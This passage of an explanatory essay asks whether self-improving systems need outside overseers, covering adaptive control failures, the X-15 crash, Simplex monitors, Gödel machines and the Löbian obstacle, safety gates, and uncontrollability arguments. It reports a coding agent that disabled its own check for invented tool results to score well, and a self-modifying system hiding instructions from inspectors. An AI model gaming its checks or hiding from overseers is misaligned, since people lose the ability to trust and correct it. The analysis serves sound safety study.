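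Annaswamy and Fradkov consider it an advantage that a controller can be safe before it has learned the true parameters. But they also describe what can happen if it never learns them. In calm conditions, the signals vary too little to correct the controller's parameters, so disturbances slowly move them until the loop is nearly unstable and the system breaks into large oscillations. The oscillations add enough variety for the controller to learn better parameters, and the system calms down, after which the drift can begin again. Engineers call this bursting, and an operator who had seen only the calm periods would have no reason to expect it.

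### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, engineers had proofs of stability for a wide class of adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happened when the plant was slightly more complicated than the proofs assumed. In their best-known example, the designer believes that the plant has the transfer function

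$$\frac{2}{s+1}$$

which describes a smooth approach to a new level after each change of input. The real plant multiplies this by

$$\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

a fast component that hardly affects its response to slow commands. With this component, a fixed feedback gain above about 17 makes the loop unstable, while the designer's simpler model would be stable at any positive gain.

An adaptive controller has no information about this limit on the gain. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the real plant's output lags half a cycle behind its input, so feedback meant to oppose an oscillation reinforces it if the gain is high enough. In the simulations, a constant command and a small disturbance at that frequency made the gain drift past the limit, and the system then became unstable. A 1983 version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*,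 traces the problem to two parts of the error equations that can amplify certain signals without bound.

The result provoked years of discussion, and the journal that published the 1985 version added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading researcher in the field. The original proofs were still correct, since the plant in the example violated their assumptions, but every physical plant has some fast component that its designer left out of the model. Engineers responded with remedies like those above, and Annaswamy and Fradkov report proofs that confining the parameters to a bounded set keeps a system stable despite some unmodelled dynamics. These proofs are harder than those for gusts, because the effect of unmodelled dynamics can grow as the system moves.

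### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

Fifteen years before the Rohrs paper, an adaptive controller contributed to the fatal crash of an X-15. The X-15 was a rocket plane that reached more than six times the speed of sound and flew above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for control surfaces to act on. One of the three X-15s had the adaptive controller, a Honeywell MH-96.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the aircraft's controller adjusted itself. The controller compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model, which in pitch was like the one above with $a_m = 2$. It increased its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, the first sign of instability, and kept the oscillation below a preset size. It needed no measurements of speed or air pressure, and it had no proof of stability. It was dependable over 65 flights,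 and pilots preferred it to fixed settings for flights out of the atmosphere, especially during re-entry.

The gain often differed from the intended value, usually without consequence. The serious problem arose when large or rapid commands pushed the electronics to their limits and hid the small oscillation the controller relied on. The controller then increased the gain even though the loop was already unstable. On two flights, this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

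On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing from an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft later drifted off its heading and entered a spin near Mach 5. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

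Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but they also identify human failures. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment before it was installed. Ground controllers kept telling Adams that he looked "real good" despite clear indications of malfunctions, and he could very likely have recovered if they had aborted the mission. Adams was also supposed to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft at high altitude, but he apparently forgot under an extremely high workload. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise emphasises how faulty electrical power and instruments affected the pilot's decisions.

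*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes Flight 3-65 as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That record is reassuring, though few crewed vehicles have had such a system.

A modern controller might have done better. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft in 2008, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off course and dived with a reconstruction of the MH-96, but recovered and completed the manoeuvre with an adaptive controller based on a stability proof. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

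The simulation doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Dydek and colleagues explicitly designed the new controller to allow for a loss of effectiveness, then tested it on that fault. The 2014 analyses describe a longer chain of failures that included misleading instruments, which no learning rule for the gain would have corrected. Dydek and colleagues do show that the MH-96's instability was a flaw in its particular design that other adaptive controllers need not share.

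### A simple controller in reserve

Adams could disconnect the learning part of his aircraft, but he had to remember to do it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, automates that decision. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that keeps learning, normally runs the system. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches to it before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

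The engineer can calculate the switching point without knowing anything about the complex controller. Take the unstable plant $\dot x = x + u$, and suppose that the control surfaces can't push harder than 1 in either direction. If $x$ reaches 1, even a full push can't bring it back. Suppose also that the monitor checks every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the learner pushes the wrong way with full force from one check to the next, and $x$ grows to

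$$(x+1)\,e^{0.1} - 1$$

Starting from 0.80, this gives 0.99, which is still recoverable, but starting from 0.82 it gives 1.01, which is too late. A monitor that hands over control at 0.80 therefore keeps the plant recoverable whatever the learner does, as long as the measurements are accurate and the switch is immediate.

Of the methods here, this one requires the weakest assumptions about the learner, which could be badly trained or even malicious. Part of the opposing argument still holds, because the monitor is itself an overseer. But the monitor can be much simpler than the learner, since it only has to check whether $x$ is below 0.80.

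The monitor reduces performance because it must allow for the worst the learner could do, so it will sometimes interrupt manoeuvres that would have ended safely. If it checked once a second, the example would have no switching point, because a full push in the wrong direction would carry $x$ from 0 to 1.72 before the next check.

### An error rate that holds on any data

Unlike the methods described so far, adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need equations for the plant. It applies to programs that predict a range, such as 14°C to 19°C for tomorrow's temperature, and controls how often the true value falls outside that range.

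Let $\alpha$ be the desired rate of misses, say 10%. The method keeps a working value $\alpha_t$, and a smaller $\alpha_t$ produces a wider range. After each forecast it sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range includes every possible temperature and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and must miss. The working value therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.

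Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives the guarantee:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the share of misses after 1,000 forecasts must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. This is true however bad the underlying forecasts are, even if the climate changes or an adversary chooses the temperatures.

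The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A program could satisfy it by predicting "any temperature" on nine days out of ten and giving an empty range on the tenth. More realistically, the misses might cluster on the hottest days, when people most need an accurate forecast.

The guarantee also depends on scoring the ranges against true temperatures. If the program scored them against its own central forecasts, almost every range would count as a hit, so the ranges would narrow until they were nearly points. The recorded miss rate would still approach 10%, as the theorem requires, but the real temperature would fall outside nearly every range.

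### What the proofs take from outside

The adaptive controller in the one-dimensional proof depends on outside evidence in the same way, because a gyroscope measures $x$. If the controller used the reference model's prediction instead of this measurement, $e$ would be zero by definition and the gain would never change, even if the aircraft were in a spin. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the argument that an isolated learner can't correct its errors about the world.

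This result contradicts the stronger claim that every self-learning system needs someone to supervise its changes. The engineer chooses the reference model and the learning rule, the pilot chooses the command, and the learner can't alter any of them. After that, no one has to inspect the gain. People still set the standard, but they do so in advance, as with the rules of chess for AlphaZero.

The engineers' knowledge of the plant also has to be right. The proof assumes, for instance, that they know which way the control surfaces push. If someone connected the surfaces backwards, the plant would follow $\dot x = ax - u$, and a higher gain would push the nose further from level. The larger error would then increase the gain again. For more complicated linear plants, standard proofs also require an upper limit on the plant's complexity or exact knowledge of parts of its structure. Later methods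 relax some of these requirements, but Annaswamy and Fradkov note that they can have other drawbacks, such as less robustness or much more computation.

Stability is even harder to prove for neural networks. In the one-dimensional proof, the terms with the unknown gain cancel because the gain enters the equations linearly, but a neural network's output depends nonlinearly on most of its weights. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, many stability proofs for neural controllers therefore assume that only the last layer learns. Some researchers instead train a second network to serve as $V$. They then have to check that $V$ falls throughout the region where the system will operate, because even a small exception can invalidate the proof. In 2021, Annaswamy and Fradkov still described it as an open problem to guarantee stability for a fully trained neural controller after its plant changes unexpectedly.

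Such a proof starts from an equation that predicts how the system will behave, as $\dot x = ax + u$ does for the aircraft. No known equation predicts how one training update will change a language model's answers to every later question. Many questions also have no reference answer, so one can't subtract the model's answer from it to get an error with a size and a direction.

Developers can still use the remedies without the proofs. A penalty for moving away from the original model works like sigma-modification, and a fixed limit on how far the weights may move works like projection. In the aircraft example, projection is safe because every gain between 2 and 3 keeps the aircraft stable. Nobody knows a corresponding range for the weights of a language model. A chatbot might stop telling users with chest pain to call an ambulance after its weights move only a tiny distance.

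## The case that a learner can verify its own changes

When designers can't prove in advance that learning will stay stable, as with language models, a learner could check each change before installing it and reject any that fail. In the strictest version, the learner must find a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to their own provability.

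The program starts with two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning program, which acts in the world. The other searches for proofs from axioms that people wrote. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and which inputs count as reward. They also define a utility function $u$, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine can add its own observations as theorems, so its proofs can use outside evidence.

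For each candidate rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof that, at some time $t_1$ in the near future,

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

If the proof searcher finds a proof supporting a rewrite in time, the rewrite takes over and may replace everything, including the searcher. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, an observation or the result of an inference rule, so it can't produce an invalid proof.

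The searcher finds proofs by running short programs that write them. Each program $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer programs. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every program with $P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A program that needs 1,000 steps and has a probability of 1/1,024 will finish in phase 20, by the end of which the searcher will have taken at most about two million steps in total.

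The search therefore takes roughly $1/P(w)$ times as long as running the right program alone. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in its order of complexity, because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But the factor can be enormous. If the programming language has ten instructions, a 20-instruction program has a probability of $10^{-20}$, which makes the factor $10^{20}$. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but the original, slow searcher has to find the first proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation was out of reach until powerful language-model agents became available, and the later systems no longer require proof.

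### What the proofs guarantee

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now has a higher utility than continuing to search. The utility of continuing includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine won't make a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. The comparison also accounts for any further changes the rewritten program will make.

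The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If a robot's axioms wrongly state that a frozen lake is solid ground, the robot could prove that driving across it is the best plan. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore useful changes it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it will never find an acceptable proof. Because a Gödel machine can ignore such changes, it never has to classify every possible program, so the halting problem doesn't rule it out.

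People write the initial utility function, and the machine can edit it only if the edit counts as an improvement under the current function. It therefore can't simply switch to a function that gives enormous rewards for nothing. This protects the function as written, which may differ from what its designers meant. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If those bits come from a button that satisfied customers press, a robot might prove that its best plan is to press the button itself.

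### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine also has to reason about successors that rely on proofs. This leads to a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they study "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents and so create a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the problem for a machine much like Schmidhuber's. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and takes another action only if it has a proof that this is at least as good. The proof must be in a fixed theory $T$, for instance the standard axioms of set theory. The difficulty then arises in four steps:

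1. People who believe that everything $T$ proves is true can see that the machine never does worse than its default.
2. The machine now considers a successor that works in the same way and uses the same theory. It can't predict each of the successor's actions, but it can prove that the successor will have a proof for any action other than the default.
3. To conclude that those actions will be good, the machine has to prove, within $T$, that whatever $T$ proves about them is true. For a statement $\varphi$, this means proving $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ stands for "$T$ proves $\varphi$".
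4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$ itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. If $T$ proved $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ but not $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ would give a consistent theory. The enlarged theory could prove that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, because this follows from $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ and "not $\varphi$". But this amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

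The machine therefore can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless successor. Adding an axiom that the theory's own proofs are trustworthy makes the problem worse. By Löb's theorem, the machine could then prove that every action, however destructive, is at least as good as the default.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much self-trust with a machine whose only goal is that a button eventually gets pressed. The machine can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It therefore waits, and since the same argument applies each time, it waits forever. A machine that uses only standard set theory presses the button, because the obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also blocks this argument.

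### Partial ways around it

A machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, and let each later theory add the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. A machine that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, but after seven rewrites the machine uses $T_0$ and has to stop.

Fallenstein and Soares find another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, and each theory can prove that the next one is reliable for a restricted class of statements. The class consists of claims that a condition a computer can check holds at every time, for instance that the AI has not yet destroyed the world. A machine could justify any number of rewrites this way. The class doesn't include the claim that the button will eventually be pressed.

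A learner could use probabilities instead of proofs. An early system that did this, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, had almost the same button problem, according to Fallenstein and Soares. Garrabrant and colleagues later proposed logical inductors (2016, listed in the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

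Logical induction recovers much of the missing self-trust. In the long run, a logical inductor becomes almost certain that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to a given length, even if that length grows quickly. It also comes to trust its later opinions. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it considers the claim at least about 90% likely. However, there is no useful limit on how long these guarantees take to hold, and because they concern beliefs, they don't show that a successor will pursue the right goal or choose good actions.

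The obstacle matters much less if the learner can't replace its checker. Suppose the same checker examines every change and requires a proof that the change preserves some fixed property. No version of the learner then has to prove that later proofs are trustworthy, because the people who installed the checker have already assumed they are. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would prefer to work on such systems, in which the learner has a "fixed meta level" but can still become very powerful.

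*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while it runs. Each change must come with a machine-checked proof that existing programs will behave as before. One accepted change gave a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so `(2 3 4)` now multiplies the numbers and returns 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still returns 3. The checker rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The system can also change its rules for accepting changes, but only if the change passes a similar check one level up. The small program that checks the proofs stays fixed.

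In Amin's system, the proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, because the checker tests only the proof. A learner can therefore propose and justify its own changes without anyone reviewing them, which answers part of the case for an overseer. But the fixed checker and the base language that defines correct behaviour are both outside the learning loop.

### A limit on statistical gates

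Most changes to a neural network don't come with a proof. Developers instead test the changed network and estimate whether it is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, examines how long a learner can keep changing itself behind such a gate. At step $n$, let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

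$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The first condition limits the total risk, and the second means that the learner can go on changing indefinitely.

These conditions conflict when safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any evidence a safe change might produce could also come from an unsafe one. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the evidence from safe and unsafe changes, and $A$ the set of evidence that the gate accepts. Then

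$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\,dP^- \le C\,\delta^{\beta}$$

by Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for bounding integrals. Here $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and $C$ depends on how much the two distributions differ. As the gate becomes stricter about unsafe changes, it must therefore accept fewer safe ones too.

Suppose the evidence follows two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the permitted risk falls as $\delta_n = 1/n^2$. We can then take $\beta = 2/3$ and $C = e$, so $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is at most $e\,n^{-4/3}$, and its sum over infinitely many steps is less than 10. Scrivens acknowledges an exception for risks that shrink more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, where the best possible gate may satisfy both conditions.

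For a fixed number of steps $N$ and a total risk $B$, the largest possible sum of the acceptance rates for safe changes is

$$U^* = N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Delta$ the distance between the bell curves in standard deviations. With a million steps, a total risk of 1 and $\Delta = 1$, the limit is about 87. A sound verifier that accepts half of all safe changes would reach 500,000 with no risk.

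The limit depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. It rises to about 3,000 when $\Delta = 2$ and to about 226,000 when $\Delta = 4$. But in Scrivens's experiments with simulated robots, the measured distance $\Delta$ was below 0.1.

The inequality holds for any rule that answers yes or no, although Scrivens presents the result as a difference between classification and verification. A verifier avoids the limit only because its evidence for safe changes doesn't overlap with its evidence for unsafe ones, since no unsafe change comes with a valid proof of safety. A statistical gate with equally clear evidence would avoid it too. The limit applies equally to people, as do the limits on monitors that read only a system's record.

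### What "safe" means, and how far the learner can move

Scrivens's own verifier measures how far the parameters have moved. It starts from a version $\theta_0$ that has passed a safety test with a margin $m$. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how much the tested behaviour can change for each unit of movement in the parameters. The verifier accepts a new version $\theta$ if

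$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{m}{L}$$

Suppose the tested version of a controller keeps a robot arm 30 cm from an obstacle, and changing its parameters by one unit shifts the arm's path by at most 10 cm. Every version within 3 units of the tested one is then safe, so the learner can accept it.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters added. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning on a held-out text. A perplexity of 16.3, as here, means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words each time. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe by this standard, and Scrivens reports that the verifier accepted 35.2% of safe changes.

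This is a fixed standard from outside the learner, but it has little to do with safety in the usual sense. A model could start giving instructions for making a poison and still predict the held-out text as well as before. The acceptance rate also seems to depend on which points were tested. Of 100 changes tested outside the ball, 92 were safe, and the rate of 0.352 is 50 out of 142 (50 + 92). Testing more points outside would have lowered it.

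The guarantee also depends on the value of $L$, which Scrivens estimated from samples. With the estimate of 0.168 and a margin of 16.31, the formula gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, so the test provides little evidence about whether the formula's own radius would have been safe. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) proves a value for $L$ that gives the ball a radius of only 0.00003 for a network with 17,408 parameters. For a robot controller with 240 parameters, the estimated radius was 0.0073. The changes the statistical gates judged were typically about 0.15 long, and fewer than one in a million would have fitted inside the ball. The learner had to make its changes about 30 times smaller to have half of them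 accepted.

The comparison between 87 and 500,000 is therefore a misleading measure of progress, because it counts accepted changes regardless of their size or whether they improve anything. Half a million changes that all stay inside one tiny ball could achieve less than a single large change.

To go further, the learner can move to the edge of the ball, repeat the full safety test there and draw a new ball, which Scrivens calls chaining. On a simulated robot arm without obstacles, ten rounds took the controller about 17 times as far as the first ball allowed, and its safety margin grew. But "safe" in that task meant reaching a minimum average reward, so a better controller was safer by definition. When the arm had to avoid obstacles, the margin in one typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the controller almost stopped moving. In another of the five runs, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe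 changes in 400 checks.

Scrivens also chained balls while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 steps, the model moved 234 times the radius of one ball. The distance check accepted 158 steps, and the other 42 needed a full safety test. The model passed every test when the test consisted of ten adversarial prompts. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final version was not safe by that standard. The distance check reduces how often the full test is needed, but the learner's safety still depends on the quality of that test, and somebody has to write the prompts and decide which answers are acceptable.

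### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had already used experience instead of proof to judge a learner's changes to itself. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself and periodically undid any changes that had not been followed by a higher rate of reward. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies a similar idea to coding agents built on language models. An agent edits its own code, for example to improve its tools, and the system tests the new version on coding benchmarks.

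The system keeps an archive of agents instead of only the current best. It repeatedly selects an agent from the archive, lets that agent modify itself, and adds the modified version if it still works well enough as a coding agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a growing tree that explores many paths in parallel. An agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. The later agents scored far higher on coding benchmarks than the initial agent, although nobody had proved that any of the changes was useful.

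An agent can also score well on a benchmark by luck. Suppose 80 agents can each solve half of all possible tasks, and each takes a separate test of 60 random tasks. On average, the top scorer will get about 65%, although it is no better than the others. Retesting the top scorer on new tasks would reveal this, but a system that keeps reusing the same benchmark may keep building on chance results.

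The agents can also interfere with the measurement. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer inventing the results of tools they had not run. One agent scored highly by disabling the detection of invented results, without fixing the problem. The researchers had chosen the standard in advance, but the check relied on output from the agent's own code, so it was partly inside the learning loop. A proof checker like the one Amin uses would not have this weakness, though someone would first have to define an invented result precisely enough for a proof.

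Even an untouched benchmark may select the wrong agents for further self-improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential to produce better descendants. Their system, which Schmidhuber co-developed, estimates this potential from the performance of the agent's whole line of descent. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which accounts for a rewrite's long-term effects, but it still relies on a benchmark to measure the descendants.

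In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Its developers leave giving them that ability for future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can modify their own procedure for making modifications. Such systems may find better ways to improve, provided they can't also edit the test that determines which changes are kept.

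## The case that even an outside overseer guarantees nothing

The argument for an outside overseer assumes that the overseer can choose a test the learner can't edit, notice when the test stops working, and act on the results. Some critics reply that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced learner. Others have studied people who already supervise automatic systems and found that these people often miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

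### Yampolskiy's argument against full control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can completely verify and control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses.

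The paper distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good.

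Yampolskiy argues that none of these types of control can guarantee both safety and control. He challenges explicit control with a paradox in which someone gives the system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has to disobey an order, and if it doesn't, it has disobeyed one anyway. Delegated control puts the AI in charge, and its idea of what is good for people may differ from theirs. The other two types give up some control for safety or some safety for control. Yampolskiy expects the system's autonomy to grow and people's control over it to shrink as it becomes more capable.

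The paradox shows less than it seems to, because a human chauffeur couldn't obey the order "Disobey!" either, and an overseer loses nothing useful by giving up orders that contradict themselves. An emergency stop button accepts only one order, and that order is consistent. The point about delegated control is true by definition, and Yampolskiy asserts the trade-off for the two middle types without deriving it. A car still can't both obey every order and protect its passengers from their own bad ones. But people have to settle that conflict for any powerful machine, and they can settle it differently for different orders.

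Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from other fields. One, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, is that a regulator that responds to errors can't be perfect. A thermostat, for example, detects cold weather only because the room cools slightly. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would lose the information it needs to do so. However, a thermostat may keep a room within half a degree of its setting for decades, so Ashby's result leaves open whether the remaining error is dangerous.

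Other results on Yampolskiy's side come from computability theory and concern arbitrary programs, so they don't rule out proofs about a particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The paper that CSER criticises tries to apply the results to a superintelligence by assuming that it might run any program as part of its own operation. CSER replies that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is weaker for a coding agent that writes and runs its own tools, which is useful because it runs programs that nobody chose in advance. CSER also accepts that a system may be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

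Yampolskiy concedes that people can make AI safer, and that a system with limited autonomy could be very beneficial at limited risk. He doesn't think this is enough when a mistake could end humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes an interview in which he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal one. Another premise of his argument is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code in its environment. For example, an inspector who checked every weight in a coding agent's network might never see the instructions the agent had left for itself in a shared folder.

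The standard here is complete and permanent safety, which no engineer has ever achieved for any complex system. Yampolskiy points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, but this doesn't make it unsolvable. His paper quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

### A machine with more effects than anyone can track

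Remmelt Ellen makes a more specific argument in *The Control Problem*, and credits its reasoning to the philosopher Forrest Landry. It concerns what Ellen calls self-sufficient learning machinery, which learns from the world and also repairs and reproduces its own parts without people. The argument has five steps:

1. To control the machinery, someone or something has to detect its effects, model them, compare them with a standard and correct them. Sensors and models have limits, so this covers only some of the effects.
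2. The machinery keeps learning new code and replacing worn parts with imperfect copies, so it keeps producing new effects.
3. Some effects happen to help the parts that caused them to survive or multiply. Those parts become more common, even if nobody intended or noticed the effect.
4. This selection works through every effect, while control works only through those that the controller can track. Selection therefore wins in the end.
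5. Machines and people need different conditions. Chip factories, for instance, use extreme heat and toxic chemicals. The machinery will therefore gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

If this is right, it doesn't matter whether the controller is a person, a second AI or the machinery itself, or whether the machinery started with good goals. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of a dialogue by Landry, concludes that external control must fail in the long term and that all carbon-based life will eventually die.

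*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into eight premises and a conclusion. Ellen and others in the comments agree that the crux is the fifth premise, which says that preserving the system's goals takes more control than any system could have. The post argues only that this is plausible and leaves the proof to others. It contrasts two kinds of physical system. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple formula predicts the pressure. Three bodies orbiting each other are easy to simulate, but tiny errors in the starting positions grow exponentially. If the world responds to AI more like the three bodies than the gas, a controller will soon lose track of the AI's effects.

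When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen answered that the reasoning is unfamiliar and readers would first have to understand its premises. One reader of a later exchange found the claim that selection must overwhelm control "more asserted than proven". Another commenter thought that some possible minds in some possible worlds would manage the task and others wouldn't, so the argument could show at most that control is unachievable in practice.

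The fourth step does have a gap. Selection may act on far more effects than a controller can track, but the controller doesn't have to track them all. Suppose a new variant of some component has a tendency to spread, and its share of the machinery grows by 10% per cycle. If inspectors remove a fraction $d$ of its copies in each cycle, then while it is rare its share changes by a factor of about

$$1.1\,(1-d)$$

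This is less than 1 if $d$ is more than about 9%, so inspectors would eliminate the variant even if they missed nine out of ten copies. But a variant that they never detect would grow from one part in a million to half of the machinery in about 145 cycles. The argument therefore holds only if such undetectable variants keep arising. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares them to the few cancer cells that escape the immune system and kill the patient, but accepts that an AI might suppress such variants better than the body suppresses cancer.

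Commenters also objected that errors needn't accumulate, because engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups. One suggested using enough redundant safeguards that the system would fail only if all of them failed at once. Ellen replied that redundancy works for aircraft software because conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what to protect, whereas a learner's code and hardware keep changing in ways the original safeguards don't cover. Another defender of the argument pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier disasters had led to tighter control.

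In *Designing for Perpetual Control*, Ellen asks whether a machine that keeps changing must eventually enter an unsafe state if only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe. The answer depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 1% risk per year, the chance of staying safe for a century is about 37%, and for a thousand years it is almost zero. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk can never exceed 2%. A defender in the comments doubts that the risk would fall like this, because a system that keeps learning keeps creating situations nobody has met before. This is a serious worry, but it is a prediction that no theorem supports.

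Ellen, like Yampolskiy, draws a comparison with perpetual motion, which well-tested laws of physics rule out. Nobody has stated a comparable law for control. A perpetual motion machine also has to run without outside energy, but a learner can keep receiving energy, evidence and repairs. Today's AI systems depend on people for all of these, so they aren't yet the kind of machinery Ellen describes.

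### People who watch automatic systems

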